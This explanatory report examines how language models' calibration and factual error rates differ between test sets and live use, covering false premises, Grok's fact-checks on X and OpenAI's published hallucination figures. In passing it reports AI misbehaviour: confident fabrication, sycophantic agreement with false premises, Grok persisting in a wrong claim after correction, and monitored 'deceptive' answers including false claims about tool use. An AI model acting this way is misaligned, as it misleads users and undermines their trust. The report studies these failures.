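*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 such questions, for example about things that don't exist. The model confidently made up an answer 69% of the time, while comparable models did so 43 to 62 percentage points less often. It refused fewer than 1% of the answerable questions, so it was neither simply unable to decline nor declining at random. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

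How much false premises affect calibration depends on how common they are. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. The shares reported for earlier collections of natural questions were 21% and 25%, and some artificial test sets consist entirely of false-premise questions. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where users often lack background knowledge.

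Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence, is right 90% of the time when the premise is true, and never detects a false premise. On a test set without false premises, it is calibrated. If 13% of questions in live use have false premises, its accuracy there is 78% and it is 12 points overconfident. On a test set of only such questions, it would be 90 points overconfident, so neither test set would predict its calibration in live use.

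Several curated test sets contain suitable wordings:

- (QA)² draws on search-engine queries and CREPE on questions from the website Reddit.
- Syn-QA² pairs artificial true-premise and false-premise questions.
- Cancer-Myth contains questions about cancer that a language model wrote and experts checked.
- UPHILL, one of the sources used by Sathyanathan and colleagues, words health claims with different strengths of presupposition.
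- SYCON, a test used in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), scores whether a reply corrects a false premise.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) varies the source and tone of a suggested answer. In some versions the user thinks the answer is right, and in others a professor insists on it. Most of these tests check whether a model resists the user, so they measure accuracy, not calibration.

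Models can also learn to reject too many premises. Wang and colleagues compared methods for spotting false premises and found that the methods that caught more also rejected more true ones. On Syn-QA², Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false premises but also 23.7% of the true ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, about 80% of the premises it rejects would be false. If only 13% of premises are false, as in the WildChat sample, and the model rejects each kind at the same rate, that share falls to 37%. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by this 13% share, just asking the model the question worked better than any of the special methods.

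### Training against sycophancy

Developers have trained newer models to agree less readily. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In an early test on live traffic, the standard model gave sycophantic responses less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

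Progress on unanswerable questions was smaller. On AbstentionBench, which includes ambiguous and ill-posed questions, GPT-5's reasoning model recognised 53% of the cases where it should not answer, up from 44% for OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3. Some sensitivity to wording also remained after the training. In tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues in December 2025, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on false claims was 16 points lower when the user demanded a report than when the wording was neutral. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, lost 49 points on the same comparison. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much the training helped.

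None of these results compares calibration before and after training against sycophancy. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, instead rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, its ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be due to chance. The model had often resisted wrong suggestions before this training, and the training may have been too weak to change that. The test questions also contained no suggestions from users, so we can't tell whether the model became more overconfident when people asked it to confirm something false.

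## Asking about viral posts

Most conversations with chatbots are private, but on X people also ask them questions in public. A user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers underneath. Perplexity, another AI company, runs a similar bot. Because these exchanges are public, researchers can read both the questions people chose to ask and the answers they got.

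### What people ask the bots

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, covers 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the Grok and Perplexity bots. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events. Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to a summary by Rand. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans than about posts by Democrats, and both bots rated the Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Because the two bots have different users, a simple comparison of their error rates in live traffic would partly reflect who was asking.

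In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges in all languages from Grok's first three months on X, March to May 2025. Users wrote 79.8% of the prompts in reply to an existing post. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose and found that 36.6% asked for information, 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, 12.5% were part of a debate and 9.9% were jokes. Politics came up in 38.0% of the exchanges, entertainment in 35.5%, science in 21.8% and war in 9.5%. About 77% of the users asked only once, so a few heavy users did not determine the mix of questions.

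Estimates of how much of this traffic is fact-checking vary. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues put it at 21.7% of 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025, and found it more common deep in a conversation than at the start. The three teams covered different languages and months, and probably used different criteria to distinguish checking a claim from asking about it.

Users usually word these requests neutrally. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. Leading wording therefore matters less here than in private chats.

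But a neutral question does not always express doubt. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". A language model judged 24.4% of the requests it coded to be rhetorical or not really questions, for example when a user tagged Grok to mock the author of a post. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that tagged it. If it skips some kinds of question more than others, the published answers are not a representative sample of what users asked.

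### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand estimated the bots' accuracy by comparing the bots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. They also compared the bots with each other on all posts that both had rated.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |
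| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |

The bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed among themselves. The fact-checkers must sometimes have been wrong too, so Grok's 54.5% agreement with them doesn't mean it was wrong 45.5% of the time. Suppose the possible verdicts are true, false and uncertain, and each fact-checker independently picks the right one 78.5% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two fact-checkers would then agree 64% of the time, and a bot that was always right would agree with them only 78.5% of the time. A bot with Grok's agreement rate would be right about 65% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because in reality the same missing evidence can mislead everyone at once.

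The gap between Grok and the humans may also be smaller than these 100 posts suggest. Wack and Warren cite a revised version of the study from September 2026, which used 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, a gap of 1.4 points, down from 9.5.

Versions of Grok that the researchers queried through its developer API did better than the bot on X. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The bot on X may have been a different version, or the API versions may have found evidence that did not exist when users asked, because the researchers queried them later. Either way, a test through the API may not measure the system that people use.

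The bots answer in ordinary sentences and seldom state a probability, so none of these figures measures calibration. Of the 24,439 answered posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. A plain "true" could mean 60% confidence or 99%. Readers have little else to judge by, since only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link.

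On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their error rates across all the posts they both rated add up to at least 13.6%, and their average accuracy was at most 93.2%. If their average confidence on those posts was higher than that, they were overconfident overall.

### Questions that come before the evidence

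A model learns from text collected before its release, so it has to search for anything that happened later. This doesn't always work. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by the magazine *Wired*, soon after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which some chatbots denied the capture.

Searching also can't help much until someone has established the facts. Bobek and colleagues compared Grok with Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write corrections and X displays those that contributors with differing views rate as helpful. Half of the requests for Grok to verify a post came within about 6 hours of the post. The median time was 10 hours for a first note and 21 hours for a first helpful one. Volunteers wrote a note on about 10% of the posts that users asked Grok to verify, and X displayed one on about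 2%.

Wack and Warren also found, in 2026, that users usually asked Grok about a post before it displayed a note. Of the 968 posts in their sample that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% did so before the first request to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. The real delay is probably longer, because they had only a tenth of the matching requests and would often have missed the first one.

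DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that reached 6.8 million views during the June 2025 war. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and got 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% named a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Afterward, Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, and its accuracy improved, although some answers still called the video real. The same question about the video was therefore harder to answer in the first hours than later.

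Accurate news can mislead a model too. Grok said another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real because CBS News, CNN and others had reported strikes on the city. Those reports were good evidence that an attack had happened, but not that the video was genuine.

Posts mentioning Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Grok wrongly said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed a building in Tel Aviv, and that real footage of burning drainage canals in Tehran came from a 2017 wildfire in California. It repeated its claim about the Tehran footage even after users posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison and X's head of product told it to take account of a Community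 Note.

Better evidence sometimes arrived quickly. ASL19 found that Grok's citations of the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh rose from three on the day before the attack to 147 on the first day and 214 on the second.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the effect of new evidence more directly. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim they were investigating to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, and asked again afterwards. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some models had described a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and all of them gave the right answer after publication. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission.

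The 39 errors don't give an error rate, because the list leaves out the right answers. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used APIs instead of the products most people use. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when fact-checks of these claims were already online, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

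In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains when a professional has already checked a claim. They asked 15 models to predict the American fact-checker PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, with six ratings to choose from. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights each rating equally. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

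Those summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the 0.90 mainly shows how well a model can use an answer that someone else has found. People usually ask about a viral post before such an answer exists.

The wartime examples are probably harder than most requests. They mainly involve images and videos, but only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample asked whether an image or video was authentic. Almost 90% concerned a stated fact. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) advises against trusting Grok on breaking news, but thinks research shows that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts.

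### Counting requests or counting claims

Users may ask about one viral post thousands of times and about another only once. An evaluator can count every request or count each claim once, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose users ask a bot about 90 ordinary posts and 10 viral ones:

| | Posts | Requests per post | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 90 | 10 | 80% |
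| Viral posts | 10 | 300 | 60% |

If each post counts once, the bot's accuracy is 78%. But 3,000 of the 3,900 requests are about viral posts, so if each request counts once, its accuracy is 65%. A bot that gave every answer with 78% confidence would be calibrated by the first method and 13 points overconfident by the second. The ask ratio is about 1.9, which means users make about 1.9 times as many requests for each answer the bot gets wrong as for each one it gets right.

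Wack and Warren report how the choice of unit affected the share of claims that Grok judged true, leaving out mixed verdicts:

| Unit | Judged true |
|---|---|
| Each post once | 51.4% |
| Each request once | 46.9% |
| Each post weighted by its likes | 50.7% |

The share is lower when each request is counted separately because posts that Grok judged false drew about 1.2 times as many requests, on average, as posts it judged true. The difference is probably larger in the full traffic, because counting each sampled post once still gives popular posts too much weight. In a 10% sample of requests, a post with one request has a 10% chance of appearing, while a post with 20 requests has an 88% chance.

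These figures describe the mix of claims, not Grok's accuracy. To check the verdicts, Wack and Warren gave the posts from 600 requests to a Perplexity model with web search. Among the claims the model could resolve, it confirmed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. At those rates, Grok would agree with Perplexity 82.1% of the time counting by post and 81.9% counting by request, so the choice between them would hardly matter. But this assumes that Grok does equally well on posts with many requests and posts with few. The sample has too few repeats to test that, since its 600 requests concerned 594 different posts. Wack and Warren also warn that two models can make the same mistakes, which would make agreement higher than accuracy.

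What to count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone about to ask Grok about a post wants to know how often such requests get a right answer, so each request should count separately. A developer comparing a model's performance across many subjects may prefer to count each claim once, so that one story doesn't dominate. To estimate how many people a wrong answer misleads, an evaluator would have to weight each answer by its number of readers. On X, this weighting may give results close to counting requests, since Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply from Grok had only 44 views.

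### Repeated requests as evidence

A model's answers to a thousand requests about the same claim tend to be right or wrong together, because they depend on the same facts and mostly on the same search results. The requests are therefore not a thousand independent tests of the model, whichever unit evaluators choose.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 answers and finds that 70% are right. If they concern 1,000 unrelated claims, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If they concern 10 claims with 100 requests each, and the bot always gives the same answer about the same claim, the evaluator has only 10 independent observations and a margin of about 28 points. Most cases lie in between. Let n be the number of answers, m the number per claim and ρ the correlation between whether two answers about the same claim are right. The equivalent number of independent answers is then

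n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 answers are worth about 33 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 16 points.

Grok contradicted itself about the airport clip, so its answers were not perfectly correlated, but many of them changed together when the note appeared. A calibration curve from one day of live traffic could therefore depend heavily on one post. If most of the 90%-confidence answers concern one video and the bot misidentifies it, accuracy at that confidence level may be close to zero that day and close to 90% the next. An evaluator needs many different claims from many days to tell lasting overconfidence from one bad day.

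Agreement among repeated answers is one measure of a model's confidence, and users of X collect such answers unintentionally. Before the note appeared, about two thirds of Grok's answers did not accept the airport clip as real, so by this measure Grok was at most about 67% confident that the clip was fake. A user who saw only one answer could not have known this. In another case, DFRLab examined over 170 answers about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent, and Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

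A researcher could collect such answers for several hundred viral posts, later check which claims were true, and plot the share of agreeing answers against accuracy. This would give a rough calibration curve for live traffic, though only for posts that many people asked about. The answers would also come from different hours and conversations, so some of the disagreement would reflect new evidence instead of uncertainty in the model.

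Even this would not reveal the ask ratio for the original decision to ask, because a researcher would also have to test the bot on posts nobody asked about.

### Claims that fact-checkers choose

Many test sets for fact-checking use claims that professionals selected, and professionals mostly select false ones. Wack and Warren compared the verdicts from three systems:

| Source of the verdicts | Share judged true |
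|---|---|
| Grok, on posts that users asked about | 51.4% |
| Community Notes that volunteers wrote on the same posts | 27.3% |
| 39 professional fact-checking organisations | 8.0% |

The last row covers about 116,000 claims, and the share of true verdicts rises to 11% if "mostly true" counts as true. True verdicts fell from 13% of the total in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. When choosing claims, fact-checkers consider whether they can check a claim, what evidence exists and how far the claim has spread. Wisconsin Watch is an exception because it answers questions from readers, and 73.7% of its verdicts in this collection were "true".

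The systems also judged their claims differently, and the first row depends on Grok being right about which claims are true. When Wack and Warren used Perplexity's judgements to correct for Grok's errors, about 50% of the requests (with a margin of error of about 4 points) concerned true claims, which is still far from 8%.

This difference is a base-rate shift. On DeVerna, Yan and colleagues' political headlines, ChatGPT 3.5 was right on about 90% of the false ones and 15% of the true ones. At those rates, it would be right on 84% of the claims chosen by professional fact-checkers and 51% of the posts that users asked about. Newer models' accuracy on true and false headlines is more even, so the difference should be smaller for them.

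Community Notes are an even more selective answer key, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes verifying posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them. A bot that called every post false would agree with every displayed note. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Renault, Mosleh and Rand found the bots accepted as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. These figures don't measure how often the bots reject accurate posts.

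Some audits likewise use only false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The two audits used different claims, so the better result doesn't show that chatbots improved between them. An audit that uses only false claims also can't detect errors like Grok's about the fires in Tehran, where the footage was real.

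## Error rates on private chatbot traffic and on test sets

Much of the evidence about private chatbot conversations comes from the companies that run the chatbots. OpenAI names writing, coding and health as three of the most common uses of ChatGPT. Many such requests have no single right answer. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, grouped about 48,000 chatbot conversations from 2023 by subject. They dropped the groups made up mainly of requests for stories or code, which are hard to grade objectively. Those groups contained nearly half of the conversations. An error rate for private traffic therefore covers only answers that a grader can check.

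### GPT-5 on ChatGPT prompts and on SimpleQA

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with two main models, the fast gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. It tested both on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A grading model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them for errors, which developers often call hallucinations.

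OpenAI also tested the models without web access on SimpleQA, a test set of short factual questions. Each question has one undisputed answer, and OpenAI chose most of the questions because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had got them wrong. The table compares these results with OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT prompts.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | ChatGPT prompts: claims with an error | ChatGPT prompts: answers with a major error |
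|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers about eight times as often as it made major errors on ChatGPT prompts. Compared with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, it gave only 13% fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA but 78% fewer answers with a major error on ChatGPT prompts. o3 and gpt-5-main were wrong almost equally often on SimpleQA, but on ChatGPT prompts o3 made major errors in nearly twice as many answers as gpt-5-main.

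### Browsing, counting and grading

These tests differ in whether the model could browse, as well as in the choice of questions. In December 2025, for the launch of GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking again on representative ChatGPT prompts and published the results as charts. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (2026), a marketing site's collection of such figures, lists major errors in 16.8% of answers with browsing off. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations* gives 7.3%, apparently with browsing on. Turning off browsing more than doubled the error rate, but it was still well below the 40% on SimpleQA.

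The tests also measure different things. A SimpleQA answer contains one fact and is wrong if that fact is wrong, while answers to ChatGPT prompts contained about 7.5 claims on average. gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, or about one error for every three answers. If the errors were spread at random, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so either most errors were minor or several were in the same answer. For someone who needs every detail to be right, the share of answers that fall short may be far higher than 4.8%.

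Error rates also depend on who chooses the facts. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on FActScore, in which models write biographies of notable people. Answering a SimpleQA question requires one particular detail, but a model writing a biography can leave out details it is unsure about. According to EliteContentMarketer, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong with browsing off, and 1.0% with browsing on.

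| Questions put to gpt-5-thinking | Browsing | Claims with an error | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Off | – | 40% |
| Biographies | Off | 3.7% | – |
| Biographies | On | 1.0% | – |
| ChatGPT prompts, August 2025 | On | 4.5% | 4.8% (major only) |
| ChatGPT prompts, December 2025 | On | 1.1% | 7.3% (major only) |
| ChatGPT prompts, December 2025 | Off | 4.7% | 16.8% (major only) |

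With browsing on, the model made fewer errors per claim in the biographies than on ChatGPT prompts in August, so a test set isn't always harder than live traffic.

The August and December results are also inconsistent. With browsing on, the share of claims with an error fell by three quarters, while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. OpenAI may have used different prompts, changed the grader or updated the model in between. In December, 1.1% of claims had an error. At 7.5 claims per answer, a hundred answers would contain about eight errors, yet 7.3% of answers had a major one. Unless the answers had become much longer, nearly all the errors counted in December must have been major, which suggests that the later grading did not count minor errors. Reported error rates for GPT-5.2 also vary a little. heise's *GPT-5.2* gives 6.2% from OpenAI's tests, and EliteContentMarketer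 lists 5.8%.

Unlike SimpleQA, ChatGPT traffic has no answer key. When people checked claims the grading model extracted, they agreed with its verdict 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. Still, 25% disagreement is large compared with a measured error rate of 4.5%. If the grader missed half of all errors and never flagged a correct claim, the true rate would be 9%.

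The 75% agreement rate can't be used as a correction factor, because the checked claims were probably harder to judge than average. In a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims, the grader would mark only about 4.5% as wrong. For people to disagree with it on 25% of the claims, at least 20% of the claims would have to be ones that the grader accepted and people marked wrong. People would then have found many more errors than the grader, but OpenAI reports the opposite.

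Protecting users' privacy can distort the grading too. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before analysing them. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor on representative prompts, but OpenAI suspects that the missing details caused false positives.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates on representative prompts in five topics: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news. With browsing on, GPT-5.2's reasoning model had an error rate below 1% in each. If those rates are accurate, no change in the mix of the five topics could push the overall rate above 1%. Users could still raise it by asking harder questions within a topic or questions about other subjects.

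### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026 OpenAI began to report errors on a challenge set of ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Its system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra use such conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the specific error that the user flagged.

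OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be "much higher than the true error rates in production" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), so they are not estimates for live traffic.

A challenge set can also exaggerate how much a new model improves on the old one whose mistakes were used to build the set. Suppose the old model gets 10% of all questions wrong, and users flag every one of those errors. The new model gets half of the flagged questions wrong and 3% of the others. The error rate falls from 100% to 50% on the flagged questions, but only from 10% to 7.7% on all traffic. Some of the drop on flagged questions would occur even if the old model answered them again, because it might get a question right on the second attempt. Comparing two later models is fairer if neither one's errors were used to select the questions.

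Users can flag only the errors they notice, and people who don't know the answer to their question may not recognise a plausible mistake. Flagged conversations may therefore contain too few of the errors that mislead people most, even though they contain too many errors overall.

The selection can have a large effect on calibration. Suppose a new model is calibrated on live traffic and answers with 95% confidence. If a question it gets wrong is 20 times more likely to be in the challenge set than one it gets right, the formula for the ask ratio gives an accuracy of 49% on the set, so the model would look overconfident by 46 percentage points.

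In the flagged conversations, the measured improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. For example, suppose the share of wrong claims falls from 10% to 7.7% while the average answer grows from seven claims to nine. If errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error falls only from 52% to 51%.

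GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the errors users had reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, and OpenAI found the largest gains when the models spent little time reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that used three prompt sets. The table shows roughly how much factual error rates fell compared with an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

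| Prompt set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with many factual claims | 60% | 30% |
| Conversations that users flagged | 60% | 30% |
| Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | 60% | Over 60% |

The small model improved about half as much as the large one on two of the three sets, and at least as much on the set in the last row. OpenAI notes that it chose all three sets to be difficult, so the error rates on them don't reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

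### Models that decline to answer

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test set from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rather than on live traffic. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate was 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

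GPT-5.5's two figures add up to more than 100% because this hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly and 37% wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%), and declined to answer the other 6%.

Anthropic reports errors as a share of all questions. On the same test set, according to EliteContentMarketer, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and declined the other 26.6%. By Artificial Analysis's definition, Sonnet 5's hallucination rate would be 50%. It answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5, but a slightly larger share of the answers it gave were correct (64% compared with 61%).

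Declining to answer is a crude expression of low confidence, and a figure for accuracy alone hides it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

The older o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it is wrong nearly three times as often. OpenAI argues that scoreboards based on accuracy encourage developers to build models that guess, because a model can score a point by guessing but not by declining to answer.

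How often a model declines to answer also affects how much its error rate changes when the questions change. If users ask about more obscure facts than a test set contains, a model that always answers will make more errors. A model that declines when unsure may make few extra errors and instead leave more questions unanswered.

### Public conversation logs

Researchers outside the companies can study conversations that people agreed to share. Ren and colleagues built a test set called AuthenHallu from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models from April to August 2023. They found errors in 251 of 800 exchanges, or 31.4%. The models are long out of date, but how the team chose conversations still matters for anyone building a test set from real traffic.

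The team kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers. They removed unsafe content, conversations with redacted details, duplicates, and questions shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. After dropping the stories and code, they had about 25,600 conversations in 24 groups of similar questions. They chose 400 of these by taking the conversations closest to the middle of each group, in proportion to the group's size.

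This keeps the mix of topics realistic, at least among the conversations that passed the filters, but it favours typical questions within each topic. If models make more mistakes on unusual questions, the method underestimates their error rate. The filters may also have removed conversations with unusually high or low error rates. Long conversations, for example, may be long because the first answer was wrong.

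The 31.4% includes more than false statements. In 157 exchanges, about 20% of the total, the answer contradicted known facts. In 85 others, it didn't fit the question, as when a user asked how to make something and the model only described it. In nine, it contradicted itself or the conversation. The error rate for mathematics and number problems was 60%, so a modest increase in their share of the exchanges could have raised the overall rate considerably.

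Three people independently graded the first 200 conversations, and one of them graded the other 200 alone. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The 251 errors fell in 163 conversations, 88 of which had an error in both answers. Errors in a conversation's two answers therefore had a correlation of about 0.56, so the 800 exchanges give about as much information as 510 independent ones. With that adjustment, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which doesn't account for the graders' mistakes or how the conversations were selected.

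Public logs may also come from different kinds of users than private traffic. OpenAI found that the rates of various undesirable behaviours in WildChat, another public collection, predicted the rates in its own traffic surprisingly well. However, factual errors may depend more on the exact questions people ask than those behaviours do.

### Simulated users

Another way to avoid reading private chats is to have a language model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,856 conversations by simulated users with 2,124 by 146 real people. Both groups had to plan a trip, a meal, a gift or a way to learn a skill.

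The simulated users wrote almost five times as many tokens per message as the people did, were nearly always polite, and gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations. The people wrote short messages, usually gave no feedback, and tended to ask more specific questions, except about learning a skill. Wang and colleagues found significantly more errors in the conversations with people. They suggest that people exposed the limits of the models' knowledge by asking for details such as weather forecasts and web links.

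If this explanation is right, simulated traffic would make a model look more accurate than it is in live use. But other differences could explain the result. Human participants flagged errors in their own conversations, while outside annotators checked the simulated ones. The participants talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. Replies to the participants were more than twice as long, which left more room for mistakes. And because the researchers assigned the tasks, even the human participants didn't choose what to ask about.

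### What error rates leave open

Average overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, because mean confidence can't exceed 100%. If gpt-5-thinking had stated its confidence that each answer to a ChatGPT prompt in the August 2025 test contained no major error, it could have been at most 4.8 percentage points overconfident on average, assuming the grader was right. The limit is 42 points for the SimpleQA questions it attempted.

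The limit applies only to the pool-wide average. If half of the major errors came from the 5% of prompts about breaking news, the model would make a major error in 48% of its answers on that topic and could be up to 48 points overconfident there. The error rate also puts almost no limit on underconfidence. A model with 95% accuracy and 60% stated confidence is 35 points underconfident, and users might ignore its answers or waste time checking them.

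OpenAI has used live traffic to measure something closer to confidence. Before GPT-5.2's release, automated monitors compared the reasoning model's answers to real users with its written reasoning and classed 1.6% of the responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI says this category includes answers that are more confident than the reasoning behind them, invented facts, and false claims about using tools. OpenAI also predicted, based on replayed ChatGPT conversations, that GPT-5.6 Sol would show 10% less "concealed uncertainty" than GPT-5.5.

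These monitors check whether an answer matches the model's reasoning, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. They don't flag a confident wrong answer as overconfident if the reasoning was just as confident, and they can flag a confident correct answer as deceptive if the reasoning expressed doubt. A model whose answers always matched its reasoning could therefore still be badly calibrated.

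OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes using the test set to measure calibration. But a model's confidence about obscure facts may be a poor guide to its confidence when someone asks ChatGPT about a contract or a rash.

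## Estimating reliability by sampling and replaying live traffic

The most direct way to measure a model's calibration for its users is to test it on a random sample of their queries. An evaluator draws the sample from live traffic, records the model's confidence in each answer, grades the answers and plots accuracy against confidence. The sample reflects the users' choices, whatever their reasons. In the harbour bridge example, about 75% of the answers in a random sample of the 2,400 queries would be right. The evaluator wouldn't need to know anything about barriers or queues to see that 90% confidence was too high.

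The evaluator should save the token probabilities or ask the model for its confidence when the user asks the question, because the company may change the model later.

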